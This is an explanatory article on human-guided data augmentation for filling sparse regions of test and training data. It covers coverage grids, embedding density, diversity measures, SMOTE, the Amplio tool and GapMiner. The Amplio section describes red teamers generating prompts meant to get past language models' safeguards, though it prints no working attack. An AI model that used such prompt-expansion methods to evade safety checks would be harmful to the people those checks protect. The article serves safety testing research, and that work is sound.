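# Human-guided data augmentation for sparsely covered inputs in robustness and safety testing

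## What an empty region is and how it can be filled

Data augmentation adds new examples to a dataset, either by altering existing ones or by generating fresh ones. It matters in machine learning because a model learns from a finite collection of examples (the training set) and is usually evaluated on another (the test set), and neither contains every kind of input the model will meet in use. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes a well-known case in which Nikon introduced a blink-detection feature whose training data included too few East Asian faces, and the software classified many open eyes as closed.

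The input space of a model is the set of all inputs it could receive. For a model that reads text, this set contains every string of characters, most of them gibberish, so people who assemble data focus on the range of inputs they intend the model to handle. A dataset is a sample from that range. An empty region is a part of the range with few or no examples in the dataset. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren et al., 2025) defines "empty data spaces" similarly.

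Robustness is how well a model performs on inputs that differ from its training set. Distribution shift is a difference between the training inputs and the inputs the model receives in use. An empty region in the training set leads to distribution shift once users send inputs from that region. If the region is also empty in the test set, testing will not reveal any failures there before users encounter them.

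Coverage is how much of the intended range a dataset represents, under a stated way of dividing or measuring that range. A dataset can have good coverage without matching the proportions of the population. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) compares coverage to Noah's Ark, which carried every kind of animal, however common or rare. Coverage depends on how the range is described, so a dataset can look full under one description and have gaps under another.

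### Counting examples in a grid

The simplest description names some properties and crosses them. Asudeh and colleagues, who work with tables of records, define a pattern $P$ as a choice of values for some properties that leaves the others open. Its coverage in a dataset $D$ is the number of records $t$ that match it:

$$\mathrm{cov}(P, D) = |\{t \in D : t \text{ matches } P\}|$$

A pattern is uncovered when this number falls below a threshold $\tau$, which has to come from outside the data. Asudeh and colleagues use a statistical rule of thumb of about 30 records, and cite survey advice to include 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup.

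Suppose a company has a moderation filter, a program that flags messages that break a platform's rules. Its testers try the filter on 620 rule-breaking messages, which they have sorted by topic and style of phrasing.

| Topic (invented data) | Plain statement | Slang or misspelling | Emoji only | Rhymed verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 140 | 46 | 12 | 3 |
| Drug sales | 95 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
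| Encouragement of self-harm | 88 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Malicious links | 150 | 31 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 10, seven of the sixteen cells have too few examples. Four of them make up the verse column, which totals only 7, so they can be treated as a single gap covering verse on any topic. Asudeh and colleagues call this a maximal uncovered pattern, meaning an uncovered pattern that becomes covered if any one of its fixed values is allowed to vary. Listing only the maximal patterns leaves out smaller gaps that fall inside larger ones, which reduces the list here to the verse column and three single cells.

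New examples of drug sales in emoji are worth adding, because sellers can write a price list in emoji and the testers have never tried one on the filter. More examples of slang that encourages self-harm are also worth adding, especially if the platform's users are young and usually write in slang, because the two existing messages are too few to estimate an error rate. A malicious link can't be written in emoji alone, because a link needs letters. That cell can't be filled, and anything a text generator returns for it will belong in another cell.

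A threat in verse is a real message that moderators could rule on, but few people send one, and the low count may simply reflect that. Whether to write more examples depends on the purpose of the test. Someone trying to evade the filter may choose an odd phrasing, and Asudeh and colleagues warn that adversaries can exploit poorly covered regions in this way.

The counts don't separate these cases, since drug sales in emoji, drug sales in verse and links in emoji are all at zero. Real tables have the same problem. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2025) point out in *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* that a row in hospital records whose minimum haemoglobin exceeds its maximum is impossible, whereas an extreme laboratory result may be a valid result from an unusual patient. Asudeh and colleagues ask a domain expert to write validation rules that exclude impossible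 combinations, such as a male patient marked as pregnant.

Grids also grow quickly as properties are added. COMPAS is a set of records on 6,889 people that the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating software that scores defendants' risk of re-offending. Asudeh and colleagues crossed sex, age, race and marital status, which gives 224 combinations. At a threshold of 10 records, every individual value was covered, but 65 maximal uncovered patterns remained, and 19 of them fixed only two properties. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 properties and a threshold of 50, they found several thousand such patterns. Filling them all would take a lot of data collection, although one new record can count towards several gaps at once, and the researchers use this to keep the number of additions small.

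A taxonomy, a tree of categories and subcategories, is another description that people build by hand. Its empty regions are the branches with few examples. Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, note that sampling from a taxonomy works only if the tree is well designed and balanced and the examples are on the right branches. Like a grid, a taxonomy also can't reveal gaps in a property that nobody included. If all 620 messages in the invented test set were in English, the table above would look the same, because language is not one of its properties.

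### Gaps among embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a neural network, that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. The sentence model that Yeh and colleagues use turns each sentence into 768 numbers. These numbers can be treated as a position in a 768-dimensional space, where the distance or angle between two positions measures how much the sentences differ. Nobody has to list the properties to compare, but similarity here means whatever the network learned to treat as similar. When Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, replaced an embedding of meaning with one of writing style, their measures could no longer detect diversity of meaning. A team using an embedding of meaning to look for missing styles would probably have similar trouble detecting them.

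People can't visualize 768 dimensions, so analysts use a projection, which reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, and plot each item as a dot. Two common projection algorithms, UMAP and t-SNE, keep items that are close in the full space close together in the plot, as far as two dimensions allow. Clusters of dots show what the dataset has plenty of, and the gaps between them suggest where to look for missing material, although the projection distorts distances.

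Counting carries over to this kind of space. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey, extends the definition of coverage to any point: the point is covered if more than $k$ examples in the dataset are representative of it. Jayaraman and colleagues put a similar idea to work as a density measure. They slide a rectangular window $w$ across a reduced embedding space, write $e(t)$ for the position of example $t$, and call the window sparse when

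$$0 < |\{t \in D : e(t) \in w\}| < T$$

A window is sparse if it holds at least one example but fewer than $T$. With a large set of mathematics problems and Granite 3, an IBM language model, most windows held 30 to 50 examples, and about 1,000 were sparse at a threshold of 10. The positions come from the model that the researchers want to improve, so the same problems leave different gaps for different models. Testing is needed to show whether a model does worse in its sparse windows.

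Because of the zero on the left of that formula, Jayaraman and colleagues skip empty windows, such as the corners of the plot. Their method also needs two existing examples from a window to make a new one. In the moderation table, the same rule would skip drug sales in emoji, the cell that most needs attention. The caution is reasonable, though, because a blank patch in an embedding has no row and column headings, so a person looking at it cannot easily tell whether it corresponds to a neglected kind of message or to nothing that a message could be.

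Instead of using windows, one can measure how far a candidate input lies from its $k$-th nearest example and treat a large distance as a sign of sparsity. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking artificial data for tests of tool-using AI agents, computes the share of real examples that have an artificial example nearer than their $k$-th nearest real neighbour. A low share means that the artificial data misses parts of the real data. This measure cannot reveal a region that both datasets miss.

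A sparse autoencoder supplies some of the labels that an embedding lacks. This network represents an embedding, or a model's internal state, as a few active features out of many. It is trained to rebuild the original numbers from the features while keeping nearly all of them at zero for any one input. Because so few features are active at a time, a person can often name each one. Yeh and colleagues trained autoencoders with 10,000 features on sentence embeddings and had a language model label each feature from a few examples that activate it strongly. For the title of a research paper on using cards to explore the ethics of AI, the active features included "Playing Cards, Game Cards" and "Ethics, Values, Morality". In these terms, an empty region is a feature or a combination of features that few examples activate.

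How the data is described can change how much filling gaps helps. *Less is Enough* (2026) compares two descriptions on toxic text detection, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. Generating examples for thinly populated clusters of ordinary embeddings raised the score from 38.97 to 45.57, while generating them for missing autoencoder features raised it to 62.60. Choosing autoencoder features at random reached 50.61, so on this one task a good part of the gain came from the description itself and the rest from targeting gaps.

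### Measuring diversity

Coverage requires somebody to state the intended range. Diversity measures do without one and ask only how different the examples in a set are from one another. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, is among the most widely used. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ examples, with 1 for each example's similarity to itself. Dividing the table by $n$ and computing its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ gives a set of non-negative weights that sum to one, roughly one weight for each independent way in which the examples vary. The score is the exponential of the entropy of these weights:

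$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The result is an effective number of distinct examples. It ranges from 1, when all are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. If four messages consist of two unrelated texts that each appear twice, the weights are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. If one text appears three times and the other once, the score is about 1.75 because the two texts are unevenly represented.

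If two messages in the moderation table count as fully similar when they share a cell and fully different otherwise, the diversity score is about 7.3, so the sixteen cells offer as much variety as about seven equally full ones. The logarithm of this score is the entropy of the shares that fall in each cell, which Wang and colleagues call Attribute Diversity. Replacing the 12 threats in emoji with 12 drug offers in emoji leaves the score at 7.3, although it closes one gap and opens another. A diversity score is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a dataset but doesn't show what is missing. It can also rise when somebody adds nonsense, because nonsense resembles nothing else in the set. This is one reason to report a measure of quality next to it, as Friedman and Dieng advise.

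Su and colleagues tested 21 such measures on datasets whose diversity they controlled by varying the number of categories, how evenly the data was spread across them, and the distance between them. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than several others, and Su and colleagues advise against it. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation with the true ordering was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, a measure computed from a network linking the embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. No measure responded to only one of the three kinds of variation, and individual results changed with the embedding model. A change in a diversity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the measure and the embedding model are named.

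### Interpolating between rare examples

The best-known early automatic method for thickening a sparse region is SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *SMOTE*, a paper first published in 2002, dealt with tables in which one class is scarce, such as 260 abnormal cases against 10,923 normal ones in a mammography dataset. The method takes a rare example $x$, picks one of its five nearest rare neighbours $x'$, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

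$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \delta\,(x' - x), \qquad 0 \le \delta \le 1$$

Copying rare examples leads a decision tree to draw small, tight boxes around the copies, while interpolating between the examples leads it to draw larger ones. However, *Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation* (2021) criticizes interpolation for creating points without reference to the majority class, so a point labelled abnormal may land among normal cases. Interpolation also needs rare examples to start from, so it can't be used where there are none. With text, a point halfway between two sentence embeddings must still be turned into a sentence.

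### Four human decisions

SMOTE uses a formula to decide several things that people can decide instead. Somebody has to choose how to describe the space, which determines which gaps can be found. Somebody also has to choose which gap to fill, because most datasets have far more gaps than anyone can fill and some should stay empty. Asudeh and colleagues have a domain expert make both choices and write the validation rules.

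Testers must also decide which generated examples to keep. Language models often produce examples that are near-copies of one another or don't fit the request, and a person may have to edit or delete much of the output. The examples kept should be valid, meaning that they belong to the task and have a correct answer that people can agree on. Generators of test images and driving scenes regularly produce invalid examples.

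Determining the correct answer can be the hardest of the four decisions. In the moderation example, a rhymed threat might be a quotation from a song, and two experienced moderators could rule on it differently. Interpolation copies the label of the rare class. For their agent tests, Wang and colleagues by default have a language model judge whether the reference solution accomplishes the task. Mistakes in the answer key are harmful and easy to miss, because they make a correct model appear to fail, and a model trained on them learns them.

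### Testing and training

New examples can be used to test a model or to train it. Testing on them leaves the model unchanged and may expose failures that the old test set missed. Training on them changes the model to try to make it more reliable. Finding failures with new examples is not evidence that training on them will improve reliability.

Filling gaps also changes the meaning of a test score. Suppose the invented filter misses 31 of the 620 messages, an error rate of 5 per cent. The testers then add 50 drug offers in emoji, and the filter misses 30 of them. The error rate rises to 9.1 per cent, although neither the filter nor the platform's traffic has changed. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* notes that averages from a sample built for coverage will differ from those of the population. Testers can avoid this confusion by reporting each cell separately or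 by weighting the cells by their share of real traffic.

Training requires different evidence: results on examples from the filled region that the model has not trained on, a check that performance elsewhere has not dropped, and ideally a control in which the same number of examples is added without targeting gaps. Asudeh and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on COMPAS, training a classifier to predict re-offending. The data included only 100 Hispanic women. The researchers set aside 20 of them for testing and trained five versions of the classifier with 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 of the others. Accuracy on the 20 women was below 50 per cent when the training data included no Hispanic women. It rose as more were added, with smaller gains after about 40, while accuracy on a random test set stayed at 76 per cent.

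The direction of that result is believable, and 80 extra records among nearly 7,000 are unlikely to have produced it through volume alone. But each woman in the test group accounts for five percentage points, so the shape of the curve is unreliable. The added records were real ones with known outcomes that the researchers had held back, so the experiment doesn't show whether generated records would have helped as much.

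## Amplio, a tool for filling gaps in safety prompts

Amplio is an interactive program for adding sentences to a text dataset. Yeh and colleagues built it at Apple, presented it in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and tried it on red teaming. Red teamers look for unsafe behaviour in a model, often by writing prompts that it should refuse or handle carefully. A team that keeps writing similar prompts will tend to find similar failures, so it has reason to look for kinds of prompt that its collection lacks. Amplio plots each prompt in the collection as a dot. A tester picks a dot and uses one of three methods to turn that prompt into new ones.

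### Interviews with practitioners

Before designing the tool, the researchers interviewed 12 people at Apple who augment data in their work, for about half an hour each. Half worked with text and the rest with images, video or code. Six augmented data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset), four for evaluation and two for training. Nine worked with small datasets of hundreds to a few thousand examples. One of these nine said their team often collects data about a specific issue and needs very specific examples for it.

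The interviewees named four difficulties. Seven struggled to understand their own data, especially how varied its topics were, and one wanted a more detailed assessment than existing metrics give. Five had trouble deciding what to add and how, and one asked, "How do you know what's missing?" Six wanted more control over how new examples are generated and a clearer view of how the process works. Writing examples by hand gives full control but takes too long for a large set. Language models are fast but hard to steer, and one interviewee called their sentence structure repetitive and "very cookie cutter". Six worried about quality. They can check a small dataset by reading it, but one called this nearly impossible for a large one.

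These answers explain some choices in the design. Amplio focuses on variety of topic because the interviewees cared about that most. It lists suggestions at each step but leaves the tester to choose among them and to edit or delete the results. Yeh and colleagues based their idea of an empty space on the interviewees' wish to find clusters with only a few sentences. Every method in Amplio needs an existing sentence to start from, so a tester normally works outwards from an area with few sentences and can't begin in one with none.

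### The plot

Amplio embeds each sentence with a model called GTR and uses UMAP to plot the embeddings in two dimensions. Hovering over a dot shows the sentence, its length and its category. If the dataset has no categories, Amplio clusters the embeddings and GPT-4, a language model, names the clusters. Testers can colour or filter the dots by category or length. Clicking on a dot opens a panel with the three methods for generating new sentences, which appear in blue on the same plot.

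The researchers considered 22 methods and kept three for their usefulness, novelty, speed and ease of implementation. They illustrate all three with titles of 2024 CHI conference papers, starting from "Card-Based Approach to Engage Exploring Ethics in AI for Data Visualization".

### Adding and removing concepts

The concepts in Amplio are features of a sparse autoencoder. Yeh and colleagues trained one autoencoder on 7.8 million Wikipedia sentences for general use and another on 2.8 million prompts and conversation snippets for safety work. Amplio stores each concept $j$'s direction in the embedding space as a unit vector $c_j$.

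One list shows the ten concepts most active in the chosen sentence. Another samples from concepts close to those ten and, for the title about cards, includes "Payment Systems, Digital Currencies, Financial Services" and "Nvidia Graphics Technology". The tester gives each chosen concept a weight $w_j$ between −1 and 1, where a negative weight removes the concept. Amplio adds the weighted concepts to the embedding $s$ of the sentence:

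$$s' = s + \sum_j w_j c_j$$

The program rescales $s'$ to length one, and an algorithm called Vec2Text turns it back into text. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then repairs the grammar. If the tester wants several sentences, GPT-4o mini also writes the variations.

In the example, the user gives "Ethics, Values, Morality" a weight of −0.5 and "Cardinals, Religious Figures, Sports Teams" a weight of +1. The result is "Cardinal Cards: An Engaging Card-Based Method for AI-Driven Statistical Data Exploration". It no longer mentions ethics, as intended, but it doesn't mention religious figures or sports teams either. The new concept added only the word "Cardinal", which resembles "card".

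Adding a concept at a weight of 1 changes a sentence's embedding a lot. If the two embeddings are at right angles and both have length one, the sentence's embedding turns by 45 degrees. Its cosine similarity to the original, which depends on the angle between them and is 1 when they point the same way, falls to about 0.71. A weight of 0.5 turns it by 27 degrees, for a similarity of 0.89. The embedding that results from the user's chosen concept and weight may not correspond to any natural sentence.

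### Turning an embedding back into text

Vec2Text comes from research on privacy. Companies often store embeddings of documents with outside services while keeping the documents themselves, and Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked whether somebody with access to the embeddings could recover the words. Given an embedding $e$ and the embedding model $\phi$ that produced it, the task is to find the text $x$ whose own embedding is most similar to $e$:

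$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Vec2Text can't try every possible text, so it repeatedly corrects a draft. One network writes the first draft from the target embedding. The program then computes the draft's embedding and gives another network both embeddings, the difference between them, and the draft's words. That network writes a corrected draft, and the cycle repeats.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first draft says he was born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974 and describes him only as an artist. Its cosine similarity to the target is 0.85. The second draft gets the year and profession right but the day and town wrong. The third is missing only a comma, and the fourth matches the original exactly.

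The main test of Vec2Text used Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), embedded with GTR. The first draft never matched the original exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidate texts considered in each round, Vec2Text recovered 92 per cent of the passages word for word. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the test with the released networks and recovered 94 per cent.

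Recovering text from Amplio's altered embeddings is harder, because they don't come from any existing text. Morris and colleagues trained Vec2Text on embeddings of real passages, and small changes to an embedding can make the recovered text much less accurate. When they added random noise with a scale of 0.01 to the embeddings, a search engine using them worked almost as well as before, but the recovered text's overlap with the original fell from 80 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. These figures don't carry over directly to Amplio, because moving an embedding towards a concept isn't the same as adding random noise, but they suggest that an embedding can stay useful for judging similarity even when it can no longer be reliably turned back into a sentence.

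Text length can also cause problems. Seputis and Langerak found that the GTR version performs best on texts of about 32 tokens, the length it was trained on, and worse on shorter and longer ones. It recovered none of the thousands of passwords they tried, most of which were only a few tokens long. Very short or very long prompts in a safety dataset may therefore give Amplio a poor starting point.

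*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends Vec2Text to newer commercial embedding models, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) adds a step meant to clean a noisy embedding before decoding it. Both papers deal with privacy, but the cleaning step might also help a tool that alters embeddings on purpose.

### Interpolating between two sentences

To use interpolation, the tester draws an arrow on the plot from the chosen sentence towards another part of the data. Amplio selects the dot nearest to the arrowhead and lists 20 of its neighbours as alternatives. The tester can also type in a sentence of their own. If $s$ is the embedding of the starting sentence and $e$ that of the other one, the program computes $n$ new embeddings:

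$$v_i = s + \alpha_i (e - s), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{i}{n+1}, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, n$$

For three new sentences, $n = 3$ and the values of $\alpha$ are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, which gives

$$v_1 = \tfrac{3}{4}s + \tfrac{1}{4}e, \qquad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}e, \qquad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{4}s + \tfrac{3}{4}e$$

This is the formula from SMOTE, except that Amplio spaces the points evenly and a person chooses the other endpoint. Amplio then rescales each result to length one, which makes the steps slightly uneven. If $s$ and $e$ have length one and are at right angles, the three embeddings are 18, 45 and 72 degrees from $s$. Vec2Text and GPT-4o mini turn them into sentences as before.

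Yeh and colleagues interpolate between the title about cards and one about a game for tourists at unstaffed cultural sites. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the new title begins "Card-Based Approach to AI" but includes cultural experiences and cartography. At $\alpha = 0.63$, it begins "Guided Travel with AR-AI Experiences" and mentions "Carded Footprints". (Both values fit a run with $n = 7$, whose steps include 2/8 and 5/8.) The topic shifts from one title to the other, but the card theme remains mostly in words that resemble "card", and it's hard to tell what research "Carded Footprints" would refer to.

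### Prompting a language model

The remaining method works on the text directly. The tester writes an instruction for GPT-4o mini or picks one from a list that a language model generated for the chosen sentence. For the title about cards, one listed instruction is to find other phrases that describe the card-based approach in various contexts related to data visualization. GPT-4o mini's response begins "Implementing a card-driven framework to examine ethical considerations surrounding AI".

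This title reads better than those from the other two methods, but it is close to a paraphrase because it keeps cards, ethics, AI and data visualization. The most fluent method therefore changes the topic least in the conference example, although an instruction that asks for a different topic could produce a larger change.

### The study with 18 red teamers

Yeh and colleagues tested the tool with 18 professional red teamers, all full-time employees at Apple. Fifteen used language models daily or weekly. The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its models to be helpful and harmless. They asked participants to make the sample more diverse so it would help red teamers get past language models' safeguards.

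Each tester had a one-hour video call with the researchers. The tester explored the data for about five minutes, then spent about eight minutes with each method, following a short demonstration on Wikipedia sentences. The researchers varied the order of the methods across testers so that no method would benefit from always coming first or last. A survey and an interview took up the final 12 minutes.

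The testers generated 1,218 new sentences in 219 rounds, where a round is one press of the button that starts generation. On average, each tester made 68 sentences in about 24 minutes and deleted about three. They rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.78 for willingness to use it again.

| Method | New sentences per tester | Rounds per tester | Ranking by usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
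| Prompting a language model | 26.6 | 4.8 | 14 of 18 ranked it first |
| Interpolation | 19.1 | 3.3 | 14 of 18 ranked it second |
| Concepts | 21.9 | 4.1 | 10 of 18 ranked it last |

The numbers of sentences and rounds did not differ significantly between methods. Yeh and colleagues point out that the sentence counts are also partly arbitrary, because a slider sets how many sentences each round produces and testers used it differently.

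To choose their starting prompts, seven of the 18 testers looked for clusters with few dots, and four looked for dots far from the others. Another four went to the most controversial or interesting categories, and three began with very short or very long sentences. So 11 testers relied on how dense the plot looked, while the other seven used a category or length they could have found in a table. Testers started from an average of seven prompts each, so all the new sentences came from at most 126 of the 1,000 original prompts, with about ten new sentences per prompt.

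### Why concepts and interpolation disappointed

Testers liked the language-model method mainly because its output was relevant and it was easy to use. One said they could go back to the instruction after a surprising result and see what had gone wrong. Four acknowledged that their familiarity with language models might have influenced their ranking.

The concept sliders were harder to understand. Six testers noticed content they hadn't asked for. One chose concepts related to surveillance, fraud and manipulation and received a sentence that mentioned people's knees. Another found that concepts close to the original sentence's intent worked better, and that questions gave worse results than statements. A third pointed out that several concepts may relate to the same harmful activity, so turning one down may leave the others in place. Yeh and colleagues attribute some of these problems to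 Vec2Text and say that adding concept vectors to a sentence embedding may not be the best way to apply them. Large steps probably contribute too, since a concept at full weight moves the embedding far from any sentence in the data.

When using interpolation, seven testers felt that Amplio had misunderstood what they wanted. Several complained that it had put two requests side by side, when they had expected a single request that combined both subjects. Five also had trouble picking a sentence to interpolate towards, and one suggested aiming at a whole category instead.

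Later experiments with other embedding models suggest that the result of interpolation depends on how far apart the sentences are. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) interpolates between "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library" and gets "I like to walk in the park" at the midpoint. The sentences share a structure, so a mixture of their parts still makes sense. The change isn't smooth, since the text is still the first sentence a quarter of the way along and already the second at three quarters. For less similar texts, *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the midpoint often decodes into recognizable text but usually doesn't meaningfully average the two meanings. Phrases from both texts tend to recombine, much as Amplio's testers described.

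Some testers found uses that suit this behaviour. Three interpolated between nearby sentences on one topic to get more nuanced prompts. Another entered opposing opinions about the same politician and thought the method could help find borderline examples of varying severity. For sentences that are further apart, Yeh and colleagues propose having a language model write the intermediate steps. Jayaraman and colleagues instead average two examples in a language model's embedding space and instruct that model to copy out the result.

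The favourite method also had weaknesses. One tester found its sentence structures repetitive, the same complaint made about language models in the original interviews. GPT-4o mini's safeguards blocked some requests from six testers. This matters for red teaming because the refusals are unevenly spread over the data. If the generator refuses to write the most harmful kinds of prompt, those kinds will stay sparsely covered however long the testers work.

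### Gaps that exist only on the plot

UMAP and t-SNE are neighbour embedding methods. They calculate how similar each pair of points is in the original space, then arrange the points on a plane so that the similarities there match as closely as possible. Every existing item gets a position, but no fixed rule connects the rest of the plane to the original space, so a blank patch doesn't necessarily correspond to any kind of missing sentence.

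Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, found a way to study what happens between the dots. They hold all existing dots still, add one new input $x$, and look for the position $y$ on the plane where it fits best. If $L(y; x)$ measures how badly the similarities match when $x$ sits at $y$, that position is

$$f(x) = \arg\min_y L(y; x)$$

The user can then change the input gradually and watch where its dot goes. Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds, ran t-SNE on them, and moved a new input in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. The input moved smoothly, but its best position on the plot jumped. t-SNE had placed points from the overlap at the edges of two tight clusters, which made the clouds look more separate than they were. When t-SNE was set to consider fewer neighbours,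 the clouds also broke up into small, separate clusters. Liu and colleagues report similar patterns for other neighbour embedding methods.

The clouds in this experiment were already two-dimensional, so the false gaps must come from how the algorithm arranges dots, not from reducing many dimensions to two.

Such a gap would frustrate someone using Amplio. The space between two clusters looks as though prompts are missing, although the data may be continuous there. A new prompt that combines the two topics would land in one cluster or the other, so the gap would remain no matter how many of these prompts the tester added.

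*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives a more extreme example. It starts with 200 points that are all equally far from one another, so the data has no clusters or gaps. Shifting the points very slightly in different ways makes UMAP produce very different plots.

The red teamers encountered this distortion when they drew arrows. Amplio interpolates in the full 768-dimensional space and then projects the results, so the new dots often landed away from the arrow. One tester said this made it unclear what the line represented. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that the empty spaces themselves may not reflect the original data.

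A tester can check a suspicious gap by looking at distances in the original space. Amplio can highlight a sentence's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. If those neighbours appear across the gap from the sentence, the gap is probably an artefact of the plot. Liu and colleagues automate a similar check by scoring how far each dot in the plot moves when its input changes moderately. A high score means that the dot's position is unreliable.

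*On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise advises against taking UMAP plots at face value and recommends checking any insight by experiment. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use projections both to form ideas and to confirm them, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations. The Amplio study has the same weakness, because the testers used the plot to find gaps and the researchers then used it to show that the testers had filled them.

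### Usefulness and failures found

Yeh and colleagues conclude that Amplio helped red teamers augment data "quickly and creatively", and write of the "transformative potential" of interactive augmentation. The study supports part of this. Eighteen professionals learned to use an unfamiliar tool within an hour, produced many prompts and wanted to use it again. Most also agreed on which method was most useful, and since the order of the tasks varied, it is unlikely to explain their agreement.

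The evidence for diversity is thinner: the testers' own ratings, and plots in which different methods and different people appear to fill different areas. The researchers did not report a measure such as the Vendi Score for the dataset before and after augmentation. It would have been easy to compute from the embeddings and would not have depended on the projection.

The study also leaves uncertain whether Amplio is faster or more creative than ordinary practice, because it never had testers work with their usual tools. The comparison comes from interviews, in which one tester described the existing approach as opening data files and "trying to hack together whatever we can", and another had no augmentation workflow at all. These accounts make an improvement plausible, but a fair comparison would also have to include a plain chat window with a good language model. The method testers liked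 best is already close to that, with the addition of a list of suggested instructions and a plot.

All the testers worked for the company that built the tool and gave their opinions during a call with its researchers, which may have made them less critical. The safety autoencoder's concepts were also likely to fit the 1,000 test prompts well, because its training data included the Anthropic collection the prompts came from. The suggestions might be less relevant for prompts in another language or on a specialised subject.

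The most important omission is that nobody ran the new prompts against a target model, so the study can't show whether they exposed any failures, let alone more than the originals. One tester asked for a way to do this, and Yeh and colleagues list it as future work.

There are reasons to doubt that more prompts would mean more failures. In one published example, an interpolated prompt ends with a question about responsible pet care, which neither of its source sentences mentioned. GPT-4o mini may have added this while repairing the grammar. A target model could answer such a prompt safely without its safeguards having been tested at all. Suppose a tester writes 25 prompts by hand in 24 minutes and 10 of them expose a failure, while another makes 68 prompts with Amplio and 8 of them do. The second tester has produced a larger and perhaps more diverse dataset, but has found fewer failures.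 (These numbers are invented, and the real ones could go either way.)

To test the claim, red teamers would need to spend equal time with Amplio and with their usual tools, starting from the same prompts. Judges who don't know where a prompt came from would then read the target model's responses and count the different kinds of failure, because ten rewordings of one successful attack reveal little more than the first. Another group could use Amplio's methods on randomly chosen starting prompts, to separate the benefit of looking for gaps from the benefit of generating prompts quickly.

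No follow-up study of this kind appears to have come out by October 2026. The code is public and described in Ecosyste.ms' *Interactive Data Augmentation*, so a team outside Apple could run the comparison on its own model.

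## GapMiner, a search for empty space in tables of numbers

Amplio's users look for gaps by eye, on a plot that can show gaps where the data has none. GapMiner searches the full space with an algorithm, and people then judge and edit what it finds. Zhang, Estro and colleagues (*Into the Void*, 2025) designed it for tables of continuous numbers, such as a table in which each row is a storage system configuration, described by the sizes and speeds of its parts. They mainly wanted to find better designs, but they also tried the search on a digit classifier and on a model that predicts wine quality, which is closer to robustness testing.

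### Too many combinations to list

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem with four variables that can each take 50 values, which gives $50^4$, or 6.25 million, combinations. Measuring 10,000 of them covers 0.16 per cent of the space. A fifth variable with 50 values would raise the total to 312.5 million and cut the share covered to 0.0032 per cent. Counting examples in a grid, as in the moderation table, would show nearly every cell as empty and would not help anyone choose among them.

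A more useful target is a point that is far from all the known ones but still among them. Delaunay triangulation offers an exact way to find such points. It joins the data points on a plane into triangles so that the circle through each triangle's corners has no other data point inside it. The centre of a large circle therefore marks a gap. The method also works in more dimensions, with tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents in place of triangles, but the number of pieces can grow in proportion to $N^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$ for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 points can give about 1,000 pieces in two dimensions and a trillion in eight. In the researchers' test on 1,000 points, the method became impractical above seven dimensions.

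### How the search moves

GapMiner gives up on finding every gap and sends out agents, which are points that move through the space. An agent starts at a random position and finds its $k$ nearest data points. It moves away from any that are too close and towards any that are too far away. The rule comes from the Lennard-Jones potential, a physicist's model of how two molecules interact at a distance $r$:

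$$V(r) = 4\epsilon\,(s^{12} - s^{6}), \qquad s = \sigma / r$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the interaction and $\sigma$ is the distance at which the potential is zero. The force is the negative of the slope of $V$:

$$F(r) = -V'(r) = \frac{24\epsilon}{\sigma}\,(2s^{13} - s^{7})$$

A positive force pushes the agent away from the neighbour, and a negative force pulls it closer. At $r = 1.5\sigma$, for example, the bracket is $2(2/3)^{13} - (2/3)^7 = 0.0103 - 0.0585$, which gives a force of −1.16.

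| Distance to the neighbour | Force, in units of $\epsilon/\sigma$ | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | +24 | Strong push away |
| $1.12\sigma$ | +0.14 | Almost none |
| $1.5\sigma$ | −1.16 | Weak pull closer |

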